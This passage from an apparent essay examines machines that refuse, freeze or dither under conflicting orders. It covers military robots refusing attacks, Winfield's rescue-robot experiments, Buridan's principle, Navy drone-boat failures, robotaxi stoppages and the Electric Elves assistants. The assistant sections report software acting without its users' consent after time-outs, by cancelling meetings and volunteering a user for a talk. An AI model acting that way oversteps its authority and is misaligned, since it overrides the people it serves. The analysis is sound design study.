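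A robot can also refuse an attack by mistake. Suppose it examines 100 houses that contain insurgents, and 10 of them also contain children. Its sensors detect the children in 9 of those 10 houses, but also report children in 9 of the 90 houses that have none. The robot would refuse 18 attacks, half of them by mistake, and would still attack one house with children inside. More cautious software would miss fewer children but produce more false alarms, and this trade-off would exist with any imperfect sensor. Grimal and Pollard compare robot refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's errors. They acknowledge that a malfunctioning system of this kind led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

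An enemy could produce false alarms on purpose. Lin and colleagues note that insurgents already pose as civilians, which makes them hard for a machine to identify. If fighters learn that small warm figures behind a wall stop an attack, they can put heated dummies in the house, or bring in real children. The laws of war forbid using civilians as shields, but the robot still has to respond to what it detects. Human soldiers face the same trick, but a fixed rule may be easier to exploit because the enemy can test it repeatedly and every robot with the same software will react the same way.

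### Withholding fire and reporting why

As a middle course, the robot could hold fire and tell the commander what it has found. It might report that there are probably eight children in the east room, how certain that estimate is, which limit the attack would exceed, and whether a smaller weapon would solve the problem. The US Navy similarly requires a sailor with conflicting orders to begin by telling the second superior about the first order.

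Both Arkin's governor and Grimal and Pollard's passive refusal include something like this. It has clear advantages over a bare refusal. If the commander didn't know about the children, she can call off the attack herself. This largely meets Holland Michel's objection, because the commander is then choosing to comply. If the sensors are wrong, she may be able to correct them, for instance if a patrol has just watched the family leave. A report also makes deception easier to spot, since she can ask another unit to look at the figures behind the wall.

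She may still repeat the order after reading the report. If the robot then attacks, its objection was only a request for confirmation, and a tired officer who sees dozens of these requests a day may approve them without reading them. If it still refuses, the dispute over who has control returns. Arkin's requirement for a second person is a reasonable compromise for orders that seem unlawful, although it is slower and requires two people to be reachable. A simple confirmation may be enough when the attack is lawful but the commander might have missed something. The software would have to distinguish these cases, which again depends on the vague rule about civilian harm.

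The commander also has to receive the report and reply in time for her answer to affect what happens. Until she replies, the robot holds fire, and the people in and around the house bear the consequences of the delay.

### When holding fire costs lives

Suppose the insurgents are shooting from the house at six soldiers trapped behind a wall. The robot can destroy the house and kill the children, or hold fire and perhaps let the soldiers die. If its only rule is to minimise civilian casualties, it should hold fire, because the soldiers are not civilians. If the insurgents are instead about to attack a crowded market, the same rule gives the robot a reason to hold fire and a reason to shoot, because firing would kill civilians and waiting might allow more to die.

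Arkin's governor does not compare these outcomes directly, because it tests attacks and has no equivalent test for holding fire. The danger to the soldiers or the market can affect its decision only through the obligations and the importance rating that someone has given the target. If that rating was 3 at launch and the soldiers came under fire an hour later, the governor would keep applying the limit for 3 until someone changed the rating.

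The law leaves more room for judgement. Protecting the soldiers can count towards the military advantage of an attack, and Grimal and Pollard cite a treaty definition under which feasible precautions depend on military as well as humanitarian considerations. A decision-maker therefore has to consider what will happen if the robot does nothing, although an attack on the house could still be unlawful.

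A robot may have options that a soldier would not. Arkin and colleagues argue that it never needs to kill in self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own survival. It could therefore drive into the street to draw fire away from the soldiers, or move close enough to use a smaller weapon, even if it might be destroyed. Grimal and Pollard similarly note that unmanned systems could perhaps hesitate before using force because no human life is at direct risk. Their point applies to a robot on its own, but people are at direct risk when it is protecting soldiers or a market.

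If none of these options works, the robot's default determines who is left at risk. Arkin and colleagues make it much harder to permit an attack than to stop one, which is sensible if a wrongful attack is usually worse than a missed one. The commander might disagree with six soldiers under fire, but she would have to find a second officer to authorise the override before the soldiers were killed.

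## A laboratory robot that could not choose whom to save

Arkin's governor holds fire by default, even if people die as a result. A robot could instead follow a rule that also counts the harm it allows by doing nothing. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested such a rule on a small wheeled robot that had to keep other robots, standing in for people, out of a hole. The robot succeeded every time when one other robot was in danger, but when two were in danger it often saved neither.

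### How the rescue worked

The team defined the hole in software as a 60-centimetre square on the floor of a small arena. The stand-in for a person could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. But the stand-in did steer away from obstacles, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way.

The rescuer relied on a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts the results of the robot's possible moves. Every half-second it tested about 30 moves, looking ten seconds ahead for each. The team explains the principle with four moves, which it rates for danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

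| Rescuer's move | Danger to the rescuer | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it makes the move that is least dangerous for the person, which here is the collision. On the real robot, the ratings worked like forces. One pulled the rescuer towards its own destination, and a stronger one pulled it towards any robot the simulator predicted would fall in.

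With one stand-in, the rescuer left its route, headed the other robot off, and then continued to its destination.

### Fourteen failures in 33 runs

The team then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had enough time to save one.

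In one failed run, the simulator had detected danger to both robots within 5.7 seconds. By 10.5 seconds, the rescuer had missed its chance to save either. It then turned round and drove to its own destination.

This happened because the software started from scratch every half-second, with no record of its previous choice. Winfield told Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, that the robot could therefore change its decision each time. The two pulls were almost equal, so a small change in position could reverse the choice.

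Each reversal reduced the chance of a rescue because the rescuer was only slightly faster than the robots it had to intercept. In ten seconds it could travel a metre at most, while they travelled 70 centimetres. If it drove towards one robot for two seconds and then turned back, it needed another two seconds to return to where it started. By then the other robot was 28 centimetres closer to the hole.

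The successful rescues depended on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the simulator sometimes detected one danger before the other, which gave the rescuer a head start. In three runs, the rescuer dealt with the first robot quickly enough to reach the second as well.

The software kept running and made a definite choice at every update. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) defines dithering as switching between goals so rapidly that an agent makes little or no progress on either. One of her examples is "thrashing" in early computers. Two programs that each needed most of the memory took turns so quickly that the computer spent most of its time moving them in and out.

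Winfield's team chose not to give the robot a rule for choosing between the two stand-ins, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds and because they wanted to test an evenly balanced choice. The 42 per cent failure rate therefore applies to a robot whose designers deliberately left ties unresolved. It also comes from a single layout, in which an overhead tracking system supplied the rescuer with everyone's position.

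### What later versions changed

The simulator predicts that the other robot will keep moving in a straight line, which is never quite true, and starting from scratch at each update corrects the error. This helped the rescuer intercept a single robot reliably. A good fix would therefore keep updating the route without reconsidering whom to save.

The simplest fix is for the rescuer to remember its first decision and stick to it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) called this "just as bad" in *Towards an ethical robot*, their slides for a workshop in Vienna. One problem is that the chosen robot may turn away by itself, or get too close to the hole for the rescuer to reach it, while there is still time to save the other.

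In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the decision software so that another program could check every possible run. To make this feasible, they used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The check proved that a person would not fall in if the robot had detected the danger and had a clear path to that person. But the hole sometimes blocked the path, so the team could not prove that nobody would fall in.

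On this grid the first person never fell into the hole, but the second sometimes did. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its destination. When both people were in danger, this left the hole between the robot and the second person. The rule for choosing a route therefore favoured the first person, although nobody had decided that it should.

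Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used small humanoid robots and added a safeguard against needless switching. About once a second, the software scores a few possible destinations. It enforces the best one only if its score is at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This margin, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents small scoring errors from turning the robot round.

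Those experiments had only one stand-in. When the laboratory tested the humanoid robot with two in danger, it still changed course in three of five trials. A margin helps only while the scores stay close together. If one rescue leads by 0.3 and a second later the other leads by 0.3, the robot still turns round. The margin can also stop the software from enforcing either rescue. If the two scores are equal, neither rescue leads by 0.2, and the robot may continue what it was already doing.

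These are all laboratory results. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) wrote that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years.

### "Runaround" and orders that balance

Isaac Asimov imagined a related fault in his 1942 short story "Runaround". His robots follow three ranked laws. They may not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the others. A robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a pool, but the area around the pool is dangerous to it. The order should take priority over self-protection, but its casual wording makes it weak, and the robot's makers have strengthened its self-protection. The robot retreats when it gets too close to the pool and returns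 when it gets further away, so it circles at the distance where the order and self-protection balance.

This balance is possible only because the strength of each law varies with the situation. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot also follows Asimov's laws, but its scoring formula always gives obeying an order more weight than any danger to the robot. When the stand-in for a person ordered it to a dangerous place, it went. The formula gives the order no weight if the software predicts serious harm to a person. In another test, the robot delayed carrying out an order until it had stopped the stand-in from reaching danger.

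Asimov's ranking would not settle the conflict at the bridge, because the captain's order to hold and the major's order to withdraw both fall under the second law. The robot would still need a way to rank orders and break ties.

### Other ways to freeze

Dithering is a form of oscillation. A robot can also freeze because its programs block each other, because it finds no acceptable action, or because it takes too long to calculate one.

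**Deadlock** can occur when two programs each hold something that the other needs. Suppose a robot's targeting software controls the camera and is waiting for the radio, so that it can ask an officer about a target. The reporting software controls the radio and is waiting for the camera, so that it can attach a picture to its report. Neither will release what it has. This happens only with unlucky timing, so the robot may pass hundreds of tests before it locks up. Programmers can prevent it by making every program claim the camera before the radio. The reporting software would then wait for the camera without holding the radio, and the targeting software could finish.

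A circular wait can also include people. A robot may wait for an officer's answer while the officer waits for the robot's next report.

A robot can stop because its planning software finds every path unsafe, even when the software works as intended. Trautman and Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010, in work on robots that move through crowds. The software predicts where each pedestrian might be, and the predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. Suppose a person's position is known to within 20 centimetres, and the software adds 30 centimetres for each second ahead. After five seconds, that person could be anywhere in a circle 3.4 metres across, which is enough to block a three-metre corridor. The robot stops, although in practice the person would probably step aside. Better software would take account of how people and robots make room for each other.

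Contradictory orders can have the same effect if the software treats each of them as absolute. At the bridge, the captain has ruled out leaving and the major has ruled out staying, so no permitted action remains. Designers can avoid this by assigning a penalty to breaking each order and having the software choose the action with the lowest total penalty. But the software can then break any rule if the alternatives carry high enough penalties. Some prohibitions, such as the one on attacking civilians, should therefore remain absolute, and the software should always have at least one action that complies with all of them.

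A robot is more likely to overrun a deadline as its number of options grows. Winfield's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 30 moves of ten seconds each. Suppose a robot with several orders tests every sequence in which it could carry them out, and each sequence takes as long to test as one of those moves. Five orders have 120 possible sequences, which would take two seconds to test, while eight orders have 40,320, which would take more than 11 minutes.

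### Why some decisions cannot have a guaranteed time limit

Some decisions could take too long even with perfect software. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that a machine cannot guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuous input, such as a position or a voltage. The name comes from a philosophical puzzle in which a donkey, Buridan's ass, starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

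The argument has five steps:

1. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. The ass starts at x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and Aₜ(x) is its position after time t.
2. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1.
3. Physical systems behave continuously. As the change in the starting position shrinks towards zero, so does the change in the position at time t.
4. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 must pass through every value in between. There is therefore a range of starting positions from which the ass has not reached either bale by time t.
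5. This holds for any t, including the time it takes to starve.

Lamport's modern example is a driver at a railway crossing without a gate. A driver who arrives early enough crosses, and one who arrives late enough waits. By the same argument, some arrival times in between put the car on the track when the train comes. He suggests that such a driver would start to cross and then hesitate, perhaps switching several times between the brake and the accelerator. No one knows whether this has ever caused a real accident, because investigators have not looked for it.

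The common suggestion that the driver stop if he cannot decide does not solve the problem, because he would then have to decide whether he is able to decide, which raises the same problem. Random disturbances do not solve it either. They prevent anyone from deliberately balancing the ass between the bales, but they are as likely to push it into balance as out of it.

Computer designers ran into the problem in circuits that detect whether a signal has arrived. If 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes, a circuit that checks while the signal is changing may produce 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer read as no and others as yes. In a note published by Microsoft, Lamport recalls that designers discovered this in the 1950s, forgot it, and rediscovered it in the early 1970s.

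Their solution was to allow slightly more time. The chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If each extra nanosecond made that chance a thousand times smaller, three nanoseconds would make it a billion times smaller. Modern computers wait long enough that other kinds of failure are much more likely.

A vehicle can sometimes gain time by stopping. A driver heading towards a tree can brake first and then choose left or right, which may take a while but avoids a crash. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and Lamport shows that if it must continue to its destination, some starting positions will always lead to a collision with an obstacle in its path.

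His principle implies that any robot that has to choose between two people by a fixed time can fail from some starting positions. But a good design could make such failures so rare that nobody would see one in 33 runs, so the principle does not explain why Winfield's robot failed so often. A robot can still settle contradictory orders promptly once both are in memory, because their times and the senders' authority codes are then definite numbers, which a computer can compare in a fixed number of steps. The difficulty arises earlier, for example when a circuit has to register whether the major's message arrived before or after a timer ran out.

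### Remedies and the faults they can cause

A well-designed machine therefore need not freeze when its orders contradict each other. Its software can compare the orders once, apply its ranking and tie-breaker, record the result, and act on it until an officer cancels it or the situation clearly changes. The machine may still choose wrongly, for example by leaving a bridge that other troops need. Designers can prevent freezing in several ways, but each can cause new problems.

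A **deadline** deals with long calculations by forcing the software to act when time runs out, using either the best option it has found or a preset fallback. It can also break a deadlock if programs have to release the camera or radio after waiting for a set time. But it would not have helped Winfield's robot, which already produced a decision every half-second. A deadline also means the software may never examine some options. If it always tests them in the same order and has time for only 30, it will never test the thirty-first, even if that is the only one that would save the soldiers.

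Programs that give up and try again at the same moment can also keep blocking each other. Something similar happened in Winfield's laboratory when two robots with consequence engines drove towards each other. In one of five runs, both turned to the same side and had to dodge again before passing.

A **fixed tie-break** works well for stored orders, because their ranks and times do not change. It is less useful for sensor data, which rarely produce exact ties. If one rescue scores 5.01 and the other 5.00, and the scores are reversed half a second later, the tie-break never applies and the robot still dithers. A fixed preference may also put the same person at risk every time, as the route rule did on Dennis and colleagues' grid, and an enemy who discovers the preference can exploit it.

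A random choice is harder to exploit, but the robot should make it only once. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot faced with an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. If Winfield's robot had tossed a coin at every update, the chance of choosing the same stand-in ten times in a row would have been 1 in 512.

**Commitment for a minimum time** is the most direct way to stop a robot from switching back and forth between choices. In the failed run, the rescuer had about five seconds to act after detecting the danger, so committing to either stand-in for that long would probably have saved it. The risk is that the robot continues after its reason for acting has gone. At the bridge, a ten-minute commitment to withdrawing would stop the robot from driving back and forth, but the robot might also keep withdrawing after the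 major had cancelled his order. A valid cancellation should therefore end the commitment immediately, but a small change in the scores should not.

A **watchdog timer** is a separate circuit that counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. Working software regularly resets the count, so the computer restarts only if the software stops responding. This can end deadlocks that the designers did not foresee. But the robot is out of action during the restart, which may be tolerable for a parked ground vehicle but disastrous for a low-flying drone. The robot may also lose its orders. If the software saves them, the same conflict may lock it up again, and the robot may keep restarting. Designers can prevent this by having the robot switch to a simple fallback after two or three restarts.

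A watchdog would not have detected the dithering, because the software was still running and could have reset the count on time. Detecting it would take a monitor that measures progress, for example by checking whether the rescuer is getting closer to either robot in danger. Such a monitor might have raised the alarm within a second or two, but the rescuer would still have needed a rule for choosing which robot to save.

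## Navy drone boats and robotaxis that stopped in the field

The US Navy had three failures in three months while testing uncrewed boats in 2025. In May a group of boats stopped while the Navy was trying to launch them, in June a drone boat capsized the vessel that was towing it, and in July one drone boat ran into another that had stalled. That December, driverless taxis blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut because many of them sent requests for human help at once and staff could not keep up. Outsiders still know little about why the boats stopped, but they know much more about the taxis because a state regulator questioned the company that runs them.

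### Boats that rejected their inputs

The Navy was launching 30 drone boats when they "rejected their inputs" and automatically idled. Other vessels in the exercise could have hit the stalled boats, and crews worked through the night to tow them ashore, finishing at 9 a.m. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Shelby Holliday and colleagues, quoted in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, The Daily Upside's summary of the same investigation, reports that more than a dozen boats idled, so some of the 30 may have kept working.

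The boats ran Lattice, a program made by Anduril, which also makes the Altius drone. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and of continuous safety and security violations. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

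Anduril blamed the towing on a software fault, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, and said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find such faults. That is a fair defence of testing, but it does not address the sailors' complaint about the company's guidance.

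Because the boats shared the same software, one fault could stop many of them at once. A commander might send 30 boats expecting a few to break down, but the spares don't help if they all have the same fault.

### A towed boat and a collision

The June accident happened at Channel Islands Harbor in California, where support vessels were towing drone boats out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomous mode off. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that an operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled the lock on its autonomous mode. In that mode, the software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, had to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object, but the boat was still tied to its towboat.

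The drone boat lurched forward, sped up and slowed down, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone boat then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain put his vessel between them while a third pulled the man out. The incident lasted about three minutes.

Of the Navy's three failures, this one comes closest to a conflict between instructions. A boat on a short towline cannot obey a rule to stay 80 metres from the vessel towing it. The rule made sense in open water, but it apparently had no exception for towing, since nobody expected the software to be running then. However, the investigators blamed the accidental message, and Manson does not say how much the rule contributed to the swerving.

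The captain could see what was happening but lacked a mechanism to take control, one of the ICRC's conditions for human intervention. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee.

In July a boat stalled during another test off California. Reuters reported that officials were still trying to fix its software when a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, built the boats. In the video, the moving boat appears to continue on its course afterwards (The Maritime Executive, 2025). Stopping did not keep the first boat safe, because the second did not avoid it.

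The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, while the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

### No proof of conflicting commands

None of these accounts shows that contradictory orders stopped a boat. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software. In the May incident, the Journal describes rejected inputs, while Anduril describes a software fault. Both accounts could be true, because a fault can make software reject a valid command.

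A machine can also refuse a single, clear command for good reasons. JAUS software rejects a station whose authority code is too low, and a boat might refuse a message that is in the wrong format or doesn't match its settings. The sailors' worry about the configuration would fit a settings mismatch, but that is a guess. A boat that received two conflicting commands could have looked the same from a nearby ship. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a log of what each boat received and why its software refused it.

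It is also unclear whether the boats froze or stopped by design. If they were programmed to idle when an input was rejected, each boat followed its fallback correctly, but that fallback would have suited one faulty boat better than a dozen adrift among other vessels.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the software first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply, which usually comes promptly.

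In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained how this arrangement broke down. The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble |
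| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to spend time moving a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of blocked roads than at any other time that day |

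Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many stops were due to dark traffic lights.

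The cars' software handled most junctions well. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars. Each car that sent a request and waited was following a design from Waymo's early deployment, when there were fewer cars to send requests.

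The power cut also overloaded emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline 31 times to get cars moved and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In the end, the mayor contacted the company directly. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

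Some of the cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistants handle each car in isolation. If an assistant told the second car in a line that it could cross, that car would still be stuck behind the first.

### Why five operators are enough until they are not

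A hypothetical fleet of 200 vehicles helps explain the overload. Each vehicle asks for help once every 50 minutes of driving, and an operator needs one minute to handle a request. The fleet makes about four requests a minute, so five operators can keep up with a little time to spare.

Now a power cut makes each vehicle ask once in every 10 minutes of driving. If all 200 kept moving, they would make 20 requests a minute, but the operators can still answer only five. The rest of the vehicles join a queue. A vehicle in the queue makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the vehicles still on the move ask exactly as often as the operators can answer:

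moving vehicles = operators × driving minutes between requests ÷ minutes per answer = 5 × 10 ÷ 1 = 50.

The other 150 vehicles are standing still, with five getting an answer and 145 waiting for one. Each vehicle now drives for 10 minutes and then stands for 30.

Nearly half the fleet is stopped after 10 minutes, and about 130 vehicles after 20. Even once the power comes back, the operators take a little over an hour to clear the queue if every waiting vehicle still needs its answer. The company would have needed at least 19 operators to prevent a lasting queue.

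Its managers could have looked at months of records without seeing the danger. On an ordinary day, vehicles ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as meeting a fallen branch or getting stuck behind a delivery van. In any ten minutes, some vehicles ask more than usual and others less, and these differences largely cancel out. The fleet averages 40 requests in ten minutes. If requests arrive at random, they exceed the 50 that five operators can answer only about one time in twenty. A power cut gives every vehicle the same reason to ask at the same time, so the differences no longer cancel out.

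The mistake becomes more tempting as a company grows, because chance variations matter less in a large fleet. A company with 2,000 vehicles could use 44 operators instead of 50 and still have fewer overloads on ordinary days than the small company. But in the power cut, 44 operators could keep only 440 vehicles moving, or 22 per cent of the fleet, compared with 25 per cent for the small company.

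Waymo's real ratio may have been similar to the 40 cars per assistant in the example. *Waymo* (2026), from the Italian news site Blasting News, gives the number of remote assistants as about 70. A Reuters analysis in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. That would be roughly 36 cars per assistant, but the figures come from different months, and it is unclear how many assistants were working that evening. The fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

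The example also leaves out some things that make a real overload worse. Stopped cars cause congestion, which triggers more requests for help from the cars behind them. The event that causes the overload may also disrupt the cars' connection to the remote assistants, and adding assistants doesn't help a car that can't reach them. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Lightsource said the power cut had affected local connectivity and delayed some confirmations.

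### One answer for many machines

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require companies to have back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures. This would help, but the example suggests that a company would need nearly four times its usual staff, available within minutes, for an event that might happen once in several years.

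Answering a question once for a whole region takes less work than answering it separately for hundreds of vehicles. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars enough context to send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests. In the invented fleet, a similar alert could go off within a minute or two, while most vehicles are still moving. But a mistake in a shared answer reaches every vehicle, so wrongly telling cars to cross could endanger people at hundreds of junctions instead of one.

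The same choice arises with contradictory orders. Suppose the general's order to hold and the colonel's order to advance reach 200 uncrewed vehicles at the same moment, and each vehicle sends a request to a human operator to decide which to obey. Five operators who need a minute for each request would take 40 minutes to give the same answer 200 times. A single reply to the whole group would take one minute, but it would also apply to vehicle 3 on its bridge, where the captain may have had a good reason to order something else.

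### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

More operators would probably not have prevented the largest stoppage of 2026. On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Local media said some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars.

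One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The doors opened, so this passenger could leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that others were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

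The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a loss of communication with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Baidu has not confirmed this. It resumed service in parts of Wuhan in August but had still not disclosed the cause as of early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

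If Phoenix is right, the cars lost their source of help and stopped for the same reason. A lost link usually affects one machine at a time, but here all the cars relied on the same distant computers. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, addresses this weakness by requiring the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. On a ring road, that might mean driving to the hard shoulder or the next exit before stopping.

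Waiting also uses up a machine's energy. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. Once the batteries were dead, an answer from a remote assistant could not have moved the cars. A military robot that keeps its sensors and radio on while it waits for an officer can run out of power too, and it may need its remaining charge to get away.

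### Differences between a road and a battlefield

A robotaxi has no enemy, and the law usually allows it to stop. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily says California requires driverless cars to have a stopping strategy like the one Waymo's cars used. A taxi company can suspend its service and collect its cars the next day, while an army that pulls its robots out of a battle may lose the ground they were holding.

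The taxis' questions were also easier to answer. An assistant can look at a junction through the car's cameras and confirm that it is clear, but an officer who has to choose between two orders may first have to find out who gave them and why. If each answer took five minutes, the five operators in the example could keep only 10 of their 200 vehicles moving.

The Navy's boats were still being tested, and according to Manson the people running the programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. These cases therefore offer no direct evidence of how an armed robot behaves when it stops under fire. The arithmetic of the queue still applies to armed robots, because it depends only on the number of machines, how often they request help and how long an answer takes. An enemy could make all the machines request help at once by jamming their navigation or sending them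 forged orders, and would choose a moment when the officers were already busy.

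## How long a machine should wait for a human answer

A machine that asks a person for a decision needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Researchers at the University of Southern California learned this around 2000 from Electric Elves, a project in which software assistants managed their meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the assistants failed at first and what fixed them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work.

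### Assistants whose users did not reply

Each researcher had a software assistant called Friday, which could delay or cancel a meeting, volunteer its user to give a talk, and order lunch. Friday often had little information about where its user was or what they intended to do. It could ask, but the user might not answer for an hour.

In the first version, Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers, one for what to do and one for when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, in effect frozen. Colleagues turned up for a meeting and wasted their time because the missing user's Friday sent them no message.

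The researchers then added a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but it also led to some bad mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
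- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

The five-minute limit ended the waiting but left the decision to software that often decided badly. The limit was also the same whether a mistake would be trivial or serious.

### Planning for silence in advance

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single limit with a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to give the user more time, ask again, and decide for itself if there was still no answer. The sequence ends as soon as someone makes the decision. The drawback of postponing is that other people have to rearrange their day.

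To compare sequences, the researchers estimated how good each party's decision would be, how soon a reply was likely, and what waiting and postponing would cost. If Friday asks, waits until time T and then decides, the expected value is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the software's decisions, and W is the value lost to the delay. The first part of the formula covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where none does.

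Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld computer. The model then gave these values, in arbitrary units:

| Situation | Decide at once | Wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, buy time, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
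| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Waiting indefinitely leads to enormous losses because the harm from delay is assumed to grow exponentially in the model. In the last row, asking gains nothing and acting to gain time makes the outcome worse, since the user is unlikely to reply even with the extra minutes.

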